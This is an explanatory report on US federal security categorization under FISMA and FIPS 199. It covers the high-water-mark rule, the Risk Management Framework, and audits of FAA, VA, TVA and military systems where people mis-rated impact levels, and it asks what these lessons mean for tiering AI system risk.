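# Lessons from federal information security categorization for tiering AI system risk

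## The federal law, the standards and the people who apply them

Federal agencies in the United States must rate almost every information system they run as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a security failure could cause. The rating determines which safeguards the system needs. A senior official must then accept the remaining risk before the system may operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, set out the three levels in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which federal staff call FIPS 199. Governments and companies that write rules for artificial intelligence now use similar tiers, so the scheme also interests people outside federal agencies.

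### What Congress required in 2002 and changed in 2014

The Federal Information Security Management Act, or FISMA, became law in December 2002 as Title III of the *E-Government Act of 2002*. Its main requirement is that the head of each agency provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that unauthorized access, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction would cause. Agencies need a common way to grade harm before they can match protection to it, and Congress told NIST to write standards for sorting federal information and systems into categories, guidelines on which types of information belong in each category, and minimum security requirements for each category.

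FIPS 199 set the standard for security categorization in February 2004. NIST issued the security requirements two years later in *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200. NIST also wrote SP 800-60, a two-volume guide that suggests ratings for the types of information agencies commonly hold. Agencies still use the guide, and in April 2026 NIST listed its appendices as a newly released dataset at the *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026).

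The 2002 act also obliged each agency to run a security program covering the whole organization. The text in the U.S. Code (2008) gives the parts:

- periodic assessments of risk, and policies that rest on them
- training for staff and contractors
- tests of the controls on every system in the agency's inventory, at least once a year
- a process for fixing weaknesses
- procedures for security incidents, and plans for keeping operations going

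These duties covered systems that contractors ran on an agency's behalf and "national security systems", such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. National security systems follow separate security standards, issued as the President directs. FIPS 199 does not apply to them or to classified information.

Congress rewrote the law in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*. Both acts have the same initials, so "FISMA" can mean either. Much of the older text survived nearly word for word, including the agency head's duty and the yearly tests. That duty remains in the current U.S. Code in the same terms. Most of the changes concern who supervises and what they look for.

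The bill was intended partly to clarify how the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Department of Homeland Security share the work, according to the accompanying Senate committee report. It left oversight with OMB and made Homeland Security responsible for administering the policies day to day, with power to issue "binding operational directives", which are compulsory orders to agencies about a known or suspected threat or weakness. It also removed OMB's duty to approve or disapprove every agency's program each year.

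Congress also changed the purpose of the yearly independent evaluation. Under the 2002 wording, evaluators tested a sample of systems and then assessed the agency's compliance with the act and its standards. Under the 2014 wording, they assess "effectiveness" instead. OMB's annual report to Congress changed similarly.

Congress greatly expanded the law's incident reporting requirements in 2014. An agency must now notify congressional committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. Its annual report must include any risk assessments of the affected systems made before the incident and say whether those systems met their security requirements at the time. For serious compromises, the report must also give the systems' impact levels, so readers can see how the systems were rated.

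Legislators have tried to revise the law again. In December 2024 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024) to the full Senate. The 2014 act was still the governing law in August 2026, when Katherine Carroll of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the regime in *Outpaced* (2026).

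### Who does what

OMB, the White House budget office, sets security policy for the civilian government and tells agencies each year what to report. Shalanda Young signed the instructions for fiscal 2025, *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), as OMB's director. The White House's list of memoranda posted up to June 24, 2026 includes no later edition, at least by title. Much of OMB's leverage is financial. Young told agencies that OMB would use the budget process to check whether their plans fit the administration's cybersecurity priorities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps agencies deploy monitoring tools and sends OMB monthly data on their progress.

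NIST writes the standards, and OMB has the job of making agencies follow them. The 2014 act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no authority to direct the Commerce Department in developing standards, and the department's own directives may not conflict with those standards.

Each agency remains responsible for its own systems. OMB director Russell Vought (2026) reminded agencies in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the agency head is "ultimately responsible" for the security of software and hardware on the agency's network. In practice, the head delegates the authority to ensure compliance to a chief information officer. That officer appoints a senior security officer, who must have information security as a primary duty.

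An authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk of running a particular system. The act refers only to "senior agency officials" who must assess risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. The title comes from NIST's procedure, and NIST (2024) defines the authorizing official as a senior executive with the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Agencies can hire outside firms to examine a system's security, but Carroll notes that accepting the risk is a government function that no agency may delegate to contractors.

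Each agency's inspector general, an independent auditor outside the chain of command, evaluates the agency's security program every year or picks an external firm to do it. Inspectors general work from a common set of questions that OMB and their own council, CIGIE, publish. A recent version is the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). A typical report is the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) by the Office of the Inspector General at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

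The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports periodically on how well agencies carry out the act. It gets much of its material from the inspectors general. For the review that FEDweek covered in *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*, GAO used agencies' own data together with inspector general reports from 2021 and 2022.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

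FIPS 199 grades harm under three security objectives, which the act defines. Suppose an agency pays a monthly disability benefit to 400,000 people through a system that holds their claims, medical evidence and bank details.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. The agency loses confidentiality if a clerk copies and sells the medical files of a few thousand claimants. The payments still go out on time and in the right amounts, so the agency may not notice for months.

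Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the information. The legal definition also covers authenticity and "nonrepudiation", which means roughly that people cannot later deny having sent or approved something. Here, a thief might compromise integrity by replacing claimants' account numbers with the thief's own, so that the system runs normally but pays the wrong person.

Availability means that people can get and use information when they need it. If the system goes down on the last day of the month and stays down for a week, the agency has lost availability even though every record is intact and private. An attacker need not be involved, because NIST counts any disruption of access to information or a system, which would seem to include a flooded server room.

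A system can matter greatly under one of these headings and very little under another. FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant's control system, where false or missing sensor readings could be catastrophic but disclosing the readings would do no harm.

### One system through the seven steps

NIST turned the legal duties into a procedure, the Risk Management Framework. Its current form dates from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37 Revision 2. The framework now has seven steps. Older descriptions give six because, as Berman explains in a work for practitioners, the 2018 revision added a "Prepare" step at the start. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a web page that NIST has since updated, describes each step in one line. Suppose the benefits agency is about to replace its payment system and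 takes the new one through all seven steps.

**Prepare.** The agency assigns roles to the people who will do the work and states how much risk it is willing to accept. It also draws the authorization boundary, which defines what counts as "the system" and can include people and procedures as well as machines. The claims database and the program that calculates payments are inside the boundary, but the Treasury service that moves the money is outside because Treasury is responsible for it.

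In the **Categorize** step, the team lists the types of information inside the boundary and rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do for each. In a sample table, NIST rates payment information low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The team thinks a leak of medical evidence would be worse than a leak of payment information, so it rates the confidentiality of medical evidence moderate. The system takes the highest rating of anything in it, and nobody argues for a high rating, so the team records the system's impact level as moderate.

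**Select.** With a moderate rating, the team starts from the moderate baseline, a ready-made set of controls. A control is a single safeguard, either technical, like encrypting the bank details, or procedural, like training clerks to recognize a fraudulent request. The controls come from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53, which contains more than 1,000 by Carroll's count. NIST keeps revising the catalog, recently to make software updates and patches more reliable. The team then tailors the baseline, adding or dropping controls to fit the agency's own risks, and decides how it will monitor them later. It lists the controls in a security plan. NIST's latest guidance on such documents, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, also covers a privacy plan and a supply-chain plan.

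In the **Implement** step, engineers put the controls in place. One component kept from the old system cannot encrypt its files, so the engineers restrict access to the server it runs on instead and record the change in the plan. The agency ends this step with working controls and a plan that describes them accurately.

In the **Assess** step, an assessor from inside or outside the agency checks whether the controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect. In this case, the assessor finds that the accounts of departed employees stay open for weeks. The step produces an assessment report and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists repairs with dates and the resources each will need.

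In the **Authorize** step, the team sends the plans, the assessment report and the list of repairs to the authorizing official, in this case a deputy commissioner. According to NIST (2021), the step is meant to provide accountability by requiring a senior person to determine that the risk is acceptable before the system goes into operation. The official can grant or refuse an authorization to operate (ATO). Here, the deputy commissioner decides that the agency can accept the risk from the open accounts until they are due to be fixed, and signs the ATO.

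**Monitor.** Eight months later the agency launches a phone app through which claimants can change their own bank details. The app also gives thieves a new way to redirect payments. The team examines the controls the app affects, updates its documents and reports to the deputy commissioner. Monitoring produces a current account of the system's risk and can lead the team to return to an earlier step. NIST presents the framework as a sequence for the first pass only; after that, an agency can move between the steps in whatever order it needs.

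If the agency wanted to put the system on a commercial cloud, it could use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which gives a cloud service one standardized security assessment and shares the results so many agencies can reuse them. The agency would still need its own authorization for the benefits system because, as Carroll explains, an authorization covers the software and the people and processes around it.

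### The question for AI

NIST has begun to extend this work to AI. In December 2025 it invited comments on a draft Cyber AI Profile and announced a workshop on the profile and on its project to adapt SP 800-53 controls to AI systems. Lawmakers and AI developers have written their own tiers, some based on what a system is for and others on what it can do.

Most of those tiers are only a few years old. Federal agencies have used theirs for more than twenty years, and auditors, congressional witnesses and investigators have documented at length what people did in practice when a higher rating meant more work. How much of that evidence applies to AI systems, which can keep changing after someone has rated them?

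## How FIPS 199 turns possible harm into an impact level

The people who rate a federal system assume that its security has already failed, so that someone has read or altered information without permission, or nobody can reach it. They then judge how much harm could follow for the agency's operations, its assets or individual people. NIST's FIPS 199 rates the impact as low if the adverse effect would be "limited", moderate if it would be "serious", and high if it would be "severe or catastrophic".

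### Three grades of harm

NIST explains each phrase with examples of four kinds of harm.

| Harm to | Low (limited) | Moderate (serious) | High (severe or catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's work | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less well | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less well | It cannot perform one or more primary functions |
| Assets | Minor damage | Significant damage | Major damage |
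| Finances | Minor loss | Significant loss | Major loss |
| People | Minor harm | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | Severe or catastrophic harm, with deaths or life-threatening injuries |

The definitions contain no numbers. NIST tells agencies to apply them in the context of their own organization and the national interest, so a loss of $2 million might be minor for a large department and major for a small commission. An agency also has to consider both the extent and the duration of damage to its work, and decide how long is too long. The firmest rule is that the impact is high if a security failure could be expected to kill someone.

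Because these are examples, a loss can also be severe in ways the table doesn't list. Harm to people includes the loss of legally protected privacy. The effect must be one that "could be expected". This seems to exclude harm that would take a long string of coincidences, but NIST does not say how probable the effect has to be.

### From many ratings to one level

Agencies rate information first and systems second. An information type is a category such as medical, financial or investigative information, which the organization or sometimes a law defines. NIST writes the security category (SC) of an information type as three pairs:

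SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency rates its most sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Information on a public website has no confidentiality to lose, so raters may enter "not applicable" for confidentiality, but they must still assign impact levels for integrity and availability.

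The full procedure runs as follows:

1. The team lists every information type that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out.
2. It looks up each type in SP 800-60, where Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) recommend a provisional rating for each objective.
3. It adjusts those ratings to its own circumstances.
4. For each objective, it takes the highest rating among all the types. This is the high-water mark, and it gives the system a set of three ratings of its own.
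5. It takes the highest of those three. The result is the system's impact level.

FIPS 199 covers the fourth step, and NIST added the fifth in FIPS 200. A system's impact level is the highest of its three ratings, so a system is low-impact only if all three are low. The team then documents how it reached the result.

The third step exists because the same types of data can cause very different amounts of harm. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of the next SP 800-60, describes three lists with identical fields, such as name, address and phone number. The first list covers subscribers to a general newsletter, the second people who have filed for retirement benefits, and the third undercover law enforcement officers. A rater who saw only the field names could not tell the lists apart.

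The last two steps amount to a single operation. If r(i, j) is the rating of information type i for objective j, the impact level is the maximum of r(i, j) over every i and every j. A system with four information types has twelve ratings, and the highest is the system's impact level.

NIST built two simplifications into this. First, no system can be rated "not applicable", even if all its information is public, because the system's own workings always need some protection. Second, NIST recognized that running software also needs protection and that agencies could in principle rate it separately, but assumed that the information types would already capture the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a database but less so when the danger comes from what the software does, as with a power grid controller or an AI agent that can move money.

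### A power plant and a benefits agency

The longest example in FIPS 199 concerns the control system that distributes electric power to a large military installation. It holds two types of information, live sensor readings and routine administrative records. NIST has the plant's managers rate them like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | not applicable | high | high |
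| Administrative information | low | low | low |
| System, by the high-water mark | low | high | high |
| System, after the managers' review | moderate | high | high |

The third row follows mechanically from the first two, but the fourth does not. The managers decide that low is unrealistic for confidentiality, because a breach could disclose how the control system itself works, and they raise it to moderate. This corrects for the assumption that information types capture everything. The system is high-impact under FIPS 200 either way, so the correction makes the description more accurate but does not change which set of controls the managers start from.

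Suppose the disability benefits agency's payment system holds four types of information. The provisional ratings for payment information below come from NIST's sample table, and all the other ratings are invented.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment information | low | moderate | low, raised to moderate |
| Medical evidence | moderate | moderate | low |
| Decisions on claims | moderate | moderate | low |
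| Staff rosters | low | low | low |
| System | moderate | moderate | moderate |

The team makes one adjustment, raising the provisional rating for the availability of payment information from low to moderate because many claimants pay their rent from the benefit. An agency that cannot send payments for a week is arguably unable to perform a primary function, which would meet the definition of high. The team stays at moderate because staff could rerun last month's payment file from a backup. Another team with the same facts might reasonably choose high, and agencies do argue over such ratings.

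The highest rating for each objective is moderate, so the impact level is moderate.

A year later, the agency's fraud unit asks to keep its investigation files on the same system. Some of the files name informants. The team rates them high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, as in NIST's law enforcement example. Fourteen of the system's fifteen ratings are now low or moderate, but the one high rating makes it a high-impact system. The staff rosters have not changed, but they are now on a system that starts from the strictest set of controls.

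### What the maximum does to a large system

As the fraud files illustrate, the more ratings a system has, the more likely it is that at least one is high, which makes the whole system high-impact. If each of n ratings independently has probability p of being high, the chance that none is high is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the system is high-impact is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of ratings | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
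|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one information type) | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 (ten information types) | 26% | 79% | 96% |

If each system had ten ratings and each rating had a 5 percent chance of being high, about 40 percent of systems would be high-impact.

Real ratings are not independent. An agency that does sensitive work will tend to rate many of its information types high, and a rater who worries about confidentiality may also worry about integrity. This positive correlation lowers the chance that a system is rated high. If all ten ratings always agreed, that chance would be 5 percent. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

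The authorization boundary also affects the result, because it determines how many ratings go into the maximum. If the agency splits a system with ten independent ratings into two systems with five each, the chance that at least one rating is high stays at 40 percent. But each new system has only a 23 percent chance of being high, so at least one of them usually stays below that level. The split can be good engineering, since it isolates the dangerous information, but it can also be a way to avoid work.

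Honest mistakes tend to raise a system's impact level. If a rater wrongly marks one information type as high, the whole system becomes high-impact, but wrongly marking a high type as moderate lowers the system's level only if no other rating is high.

### What the level leaves out

The high-water mark gives a system a single level, which leaves out several things that someone deciding how to spend a security budget would want to know about the system's risk.

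The first is likelihood. Suppose one system has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing 100 units, and another has a one in two chance of losing 10. The second system's expected yearly loss is 5 units, fifty times the first's 0.1, so it is the more urgent problem. The first could still have the higher impact level, because a level measures only how bad a failure would be. The level also doesn't depend on who might attack or how easily, so a system in a locked room can have the same level as one with a public phone app. Under FIPS 199, agencies are supposed to deal with such differences afterwards, by combining the category with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk.

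The definitions do not take into account how many people are harmed. Their examples of harm to individuals distinguish minor injury from death, but not one victim from a million. The number can matter indirectly, because a huge leak may cost a great deal of money or cripple an agency. The 2015 breach at OPM affected at least 21.5 million people, and GAO's *Agencies Need to Improve Controls over Selected High-Impact Systems* (2016) cited it as an example of a catastrophic effect on an agency's mission and on national security. An agency that considered only the harm to each affected person, rather than to the organization and the country, might well have rated the impact moderate.

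The maximum also misses harm that arises only when someone combines data. A list of names and a list of clinic appointments may each be rated low, which makes their maximum low, but together they may reveal who is being treated for what. NIST acknowledges in the 2024 draft that some information types pose no privacy risk until an agency combines them with others. Under the draft, the team addresses this in a review before it settles the system's category, when it considers aggregation and other factors, such as critical system functions and connections to other systems. The team must therefore notice the problem and raise the rating by hand.

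NIST's main argument for taking the maximum is that the three objectives depend on one another. FIPS 200 says that in most cases a compromise of one "ultimately affects the other security objectives as well." In the benefits system, a thief who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality, and can then use the password to change bank details (a loss of integrity) and lock everyone else out (a loss of availability). It would make little sense to guard the password lightly because the agency had rated confidentiality low.

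This argument is persuasive for deliberate attacks but weaker for accidents, since a flooded server room makes records unavailable without exposing or altering them. It also concerns the three objectives, and doesn't directly explain why staff rosters should share a level with fraud files. A footnote in FIPS 199 is more helpful on that point. It requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files and network routing tables, at a level that matches the most sensitive user information on the system. The rosters and the fraud files rely on the same password file, so much of the stricter protection is needed anyway.

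The objection is that many systems end up with more protection than they need. GAO gives the example of a system rated high for confidentiality but low for integrity and availability, which counts as high-impact overall. A week-long outage of that system would do little harm, yet its team starts with the high baseline's safeguards for backup and recovery. Choosing controls separately for each objective would avoid this, but NIST does not sort its controls by objective. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) groups them by impact level to give each class of system a general protection capability. Whether the extra protection is justified depends on how much more work a higher level requires.

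### What a level requires

SP 800-53B has tables for twenty families of controls, and a mark in the low, moderate or high column means the control belongs to that baseline. The totals below come from an independent tally, cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, and include enhancements, which are additions that strengthen a basic control.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 149 | 287 | 370 |
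| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 |
| Awareness and training | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 |

Moving from low to moderate adds 138 items, nearly doubling the list, and moving from moderate to high adds 83. In 2016, when agencies used an earlier edition of the catalog, GAO also reported 83 controls specific to high-impact systems. The number of access control items more than triples between low and moderate, while the number of training items hardly changes between levels. These counts are a poor guide to the work or money required, because one control might take an afternoon of paperwork and another might take a new data center.

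FIPS 200 requires agencies to start with the baseline and use every control in it unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception. NIST notes that the law does not provide for waivers. A separate privacy baseline applies at every impact level.

Tailoring is the main protection against a level that fits badly. NIST describes several ways to do it:

- The team can rely on common controls, which another part of the agency provides for many systems at once. A single guarded building can protect fifty systems, so this often saves money.
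- It can leave out a control that does not apply to a particular component.
- It can substitute a compensating control, as the benefits agency did when one component could not encrypt its files.
- It can set the values that NIST leaves open in the text of a control.
- It can add controls that the baseline lacks.

The team may consider cost and schedule when deciding which controls to drop, but it must account for every control in the baseline and record its reasons for dropping any of them. The responsible officials approve those reasons along with the security plan. The team cannot drop a control that a law or federal policy requires, and OMB may forbid tailoring in particular cases. If a system is rated too high, the team can therefore remove some of the excess controls, provided it justifies each removal.

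Tailoring should also add controls where a system does not fit the assumptions behind the baselines. NIST assumed networked, general-purpose systems with several users and information that remains useful for days or longer. It did not assume malicious insiders or "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers who work their way into an organization and stay there. Where those threats exist, NIST says an agency will probably need more controls. When GAO surveyed the eighteen large agencies that had high-impact systems, the agencies named foreign nations and malicious insiders as the most serious threats to those systems. An agency that adopted the high baseline unchanged could therefore comply with FIPS 200 and still be poorly prepared for the threats it considered most serious.

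A high impact level can also give a system priority for security testing. In fiscal 2005, agencies had tested the security controls on 83 percent of high-impact systems, compared with 72 percent of all systems. OMB's *FY 2005 Report to Congress* (2006) cited this as evidence that agencies were prioritizing properly. A decade later, however, GAO examined eight systems at four agencies, each rated high for all three objectives, and found weaknesses in access controls, the patching of known flaws and contingency plans.

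### How federal systems divide among the levels

Agencies first reported their ratings to OMB for fiscal 2005. OMB gave separate counts for systems that agencies managed themselves and systems that contractors or other organizations managed for them.

| Impact level | Agency systems | Contractor systems | Total | Share of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,646 | 295 | 1,941 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2,497 | 252 | 2,749 | 27% |
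| Low | 4,456 | 168 | 4,624 | 45% |
| Not yet rated | 585 | 390 | 975 | 9% |
| Total | 9,184 | 1,105 | 10,289 | 100% |

Low was the most common level by a wide margin. More than a third of the contractor systems did not yet have a rating. Of those that did, 41 percent were high, compared with 19 percent of the systems that agencies ran. Agencies may have given contractors more sensitive work than one might expect, or they may have rated the most important contractor systems first, but the counts don't show which.

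Ten years later, in fiscal 2015, the high-impact share was much smaller. According to GAO, the 24 largest agencies reported 912 high-impact systems out of 9,714, or about 9 percent. The two years do not cover exactly the same agencies, but the number of high-impact systems had fallen by more than half while the total had barely changed. The totals do not show why the number fell. Agencies might have consolidated or retired systems, corrected early ratings that were too cautious, or found reasons to rate lower.

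Six of the 24 agencies reported no high-impact systems: the Departments of Labor and of Housing and Urban Development, the National Science Foundation, the Small Business Administration, the Agency for International Development and the Social Security Administration. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to tens of millions of people and holds their earnings records, but under FIPS 199 its size does not by itself make any of its systems high-impact.

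If every system had ten independent ratings, the 2015 high-impact share of 9 percent would mean that agencies chose "high" for only about 1 percent of ratings. Correlation between ratings would raise that figure. Taking the maximum rating did not make most systems high-impact at these agencies. Any over-rating must have been mostly between low and moderate, where the number of controls rises fastest.

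One purpose of FIPS 199 was consistent reporting to OMB and Congress, and agencies still report their systems by impact level. The first question in CISA's *FY 2025 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025) covers how many unclassified systems each part of an agency operates at each level. The public gets less detail from OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), which has sections on incidents, privacy and progress toward newer security designs but lists no breakdown by impact level in its table of contents.

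### The unfinished revision of SP 800-60

Every rating starts from the provisional ratings in SP 800-60, so their age matters. The current catalog dates from August 2008. NIST published a working draft of a replacement in January 2024 and took comments until March. The draft is mostly an outline. It proposes a new list of information types but leaves out the provisional ratings, which NIST plans to supply later and maintain online.

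The main change would be more attention to privacy. NIST wants teams to consider how a security failure would affect the people described in the data, at each stage from collection to deletion. It also proposes to align the list with the National Archives' registry of "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but which a law or policy requires agencies to protect. Agencies should rate such information at least moderate for confidentiality. Because of the high-water mark, one such information type rules out a low rating for the whole system, so aligning the lists more closely could make low ratings harder to justify.

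NIST promised a full public draft after the comment period. In April 2026, *NIST Updates* (Takamura, 2026) still listed the revised second volume, which contains the information types and their ratings, as upcoming. By early December 2026, the January 2024 draft was still the newest on NIST's page for the revision, and agencies were still starting from the 2008 ratings.

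## How impact levels are chosen and gamed in practice

The system owner, the employee responsible for buying, building, running and maintaining the system, usually proposes the impact level. The controls that a higher level requires use up the owner's budget and time. At the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, the owner meets with the people responsible for the information and someone from the cybersecurity office. They agree on the ratings and the owner signs the result, according to *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019), an audit by TVA's office of inspector general.

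This arrangement makes sense because the owner knows best what the system holds, but owners have other priorities. *The Federal System Owner in the Age of Continuous Authorization* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026) describes how ownership long meant meeting delivery milestones, answering for a budget and getting through periodic authorizations. Carroll finds much the same in military programs, where superiors judge managers on the capabilities they deliver, and good security is only "the absence of failure". The authorizing official, by contrast, answers for breaches but not for costs or delays, and so has little reason to object when a rating is needlessly high.

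Ratings go wrong in four main ways. An owner may rate a system too low to save money, or too high as a precaution or to make it look important. A team may draw the authorization boundary so that the sensitive parts fall outside it, or copy an old rating without checking whether it still fits.

### Air traffic systems that nobody rated high

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Air Traffic Organization guides aircraft through US airspace. Many of its systems provided safety-critical services, but until 2017 the FAA had apparently never rated any of its systems above moderate, according to a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation OIG. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with FIPS 199, under which a system is high-impact if its failure could be expected to kill someone.

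In August 2017 the FAA told program managers that it was raising 61 systems to high impact. Many owners appealed to a board the FAA had convened, and 50 of the 61 were high-impact by the end of the process, so the board evidently did not approve every increase automatically. The inspector general gave these figures in the notice *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*.

By August 2021 the number had fallen to 45, and the public summaries do not explain why. HSToday, a homeland security magazine, noted that the department had redacted much of that year's audit report for security reasons. One public finding was that the FAA was not holding owners responsible for fixing missing controls.

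The inspector general audited the same 45 systems again and published the results in 2026. The FAA had still not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 required controls, or 11 percent, according to HSToday. That is an average of about 41 incomplete controls out of 361 per system. For 15 of the systems, the FAA had selected controls from an outdated edition of NIST's catalog.

More than eight years after the FAA announced the new ratings, its systems had been relabeled but still lacked some of the protections the ratings require. The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. It said many of the systems would need major modifications or replacement, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. An owner who starts with a low rating therefore saves money at first, but may build a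 system that is very hard to upgrade to a higher level.

### A hospital complaints system rated low

Patient advocates at veterans' hospitals record complaints in a system called PATS-R, which also gives users access to medical records. In January 2023 the system's owner, its security officer and a privacy officer assessed it and recommended a high rating, but officials in the technology office of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) kept it at low. The VA Office of Inspector General describes these events in *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026).

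The owner took part in the assessment that recommended a high rating, so this is not a simple case of an owner rating too low to save money. But the department had a reason to avoid a high rating. It treated PATS-R as an "assess-only minor application", a small program that takes many of its controls from the platform it runs on, and only applications rated low or moderate qualify for that lighter treatment. The auditors do not say whether this influenced anyone.

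They questioned the low rating in March 2025, and officials soon raised it to moderate. The officials assumed that moderate was high enough because PATS-R restricted what each user could see by job. But an impact level measures potential harm, not its likelihood, so an access restriction doesn't justify a lower rating.

The restriction did not work either. One user had moved from nurse manager to facility manager and no longer needed medical records. A coordinator turned on the setting meant to hide those records, but the user could still open them. VA demonstrated a fix in December 2025. It later completed another assessment and kept the moderate level, although the auditors had warned that moderate might not be enough.

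VA could have better justified a lower rating by taking the medical records out of the system. The auditors surveyed a sample of 261 active users. Of those who responded, 77 percent had never used PATS-R to view medical records and did not know they could, and 89 percent said that losing this access would not affect their work. The auditors recommended that VA reconsider whether anyone needed the access.

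### Old ratings and missing parts

VA also kept PATS-R's low rating through a major change. In November 2023 the department moved the system from its own stand-alone hardware to a cloud platform and put a different office in charge. Department policy required VA to reassess the impact level, but it did not. The owner later agreed that this should have happened but could not justify why it hadn't. The team taking over had asked for the memo that recorded the original categorization, but none existed. Without the reasons for the rating, the team would have had difficulty checking it.

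NIST's guidance tells agencies to revisit each rating at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change. At TVA, the auditors reviewed categorization documents for 37 systems, dated from June 2015 to October 2018. They confirmed that staff had revisited 32 within three years, but found no adequate record for the other five. Staff said they had put off revisiting three of the five because those systems were already rated low.

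When time is limited, it makes sense to check the systems rated most dangerous first. That order relies on ratings that may be wrong, so a system mistakenly rated low will be among the last checked. TVA also had a backlog of items it had never rated: 75 websites, 19 systems that held private information and 46 components of larger systems.

Unrated components matter because a system's level depends on what its team counts as part of it. Suppose the disability benefits agency moves its fraud files, which name informants, into a separate database. The payment system can then go back to moderate. If the database has its own administrators and only a narrow connection to the payment system, the agency has made the informants safer and saved money. If the same passwords open both, the agency still saves the money, but a thief who breaks into the payment system can still reach the informants' names.

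Raters are supposed to guard against this by considering the systems that theirs connects to. The TVA auditors checked how staff had done this for ten systems that supported critical infrastructure. Staff had properly considered and documented the connections for four. For three others, they mentioned connections but did not name the connected systems, and for two, they listed connected systems, some of which had no rating. The auditors could not confirm the connections of the tenth.

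Raters should also consider the effects of combining information and of losing the whole system. TVA staff said they did this but had not documented it. TVA generates electricity, yet it said its process focused more on keeping data available than on keeping systems available.

The auditors still judged parts of TVA's process effective, and they did not attribute any of these gaps to a deliberate attempt to get a lower rating. Boundary gaming is hard to prove because a system diagram can look the same whether the systems were separated for sensible reasons or to evade a higher rating.

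### Levels 4 and 5 in the military

Military programs sometimes have reason to rate their systems too high. The Defense Department has its own impact levels, and levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive but unclassified information. According to Carroll, a system belongs at level 5, which has more demanding and expensive requirements, if it is a "national security system".

People disagree about what counts as a national security system. The definition in a footnote to DoD OIG's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) includes intelligence, command and weapons systems, as well as those used in the "direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", a phrase that can be read broadly. Carroll reports that some guidance lets commanders designate their own systems according to how important they think the mission is, and commanders tend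 to think their systems are critical. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* points out that civilian agencies also run national security systems, so some owners outside the military face the same question.

Carroll illustrates the problem with a hypothetical manager who wants to supply the military with a swarm of drones. The contractor needs an unclassified copy of the system for developing and testing software. Since the copy would not be used in any mission, level 4 might well be correct. But experienced managers warn that moving from level 4 to level 5 partway through is far more disruptive than starting at 5. In Carroll's scenario, most programs have already hardened their development environments to level 5 as a precaution, and the manager does the same.

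The scenario draws on interviews and other accounts from practitioners, but Carroll has no count of how many programs do this. The logic is still convincing. Suppose starting at level 5 costs an extra $400,000 and moving up to it later costs $2 million. Starting at 5 is then cheaper on average if the chance of having to move exceeds 20 percent ($400,000 / $2 million). In general, a manager who cares only about money should start high when the chance of a forced move exceeds the extra cost of starting high divided by the cost of moving up later.

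The same rule can explain ratings that are too low. If nobody is likely to challenge a low rating, the owner saves money by choosing it, even if correcting it later would be extremely expensive. A new military program has to satisfy an authorizing official before launch, whereas owners at the FAA could go years without anyone asking why their systems were not rated high. Whether owners rate too high or too low may therefore depend less on their character than on how likely they think someone is to check.

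### How much of this is deliberate?

The published evidence that ratings were wrong is much stronger than the evidence that anyone knowingly chose a wrong one. The public findings from the FAA, VA and TVA audits include no accusation that an official falsified a rating to save money.

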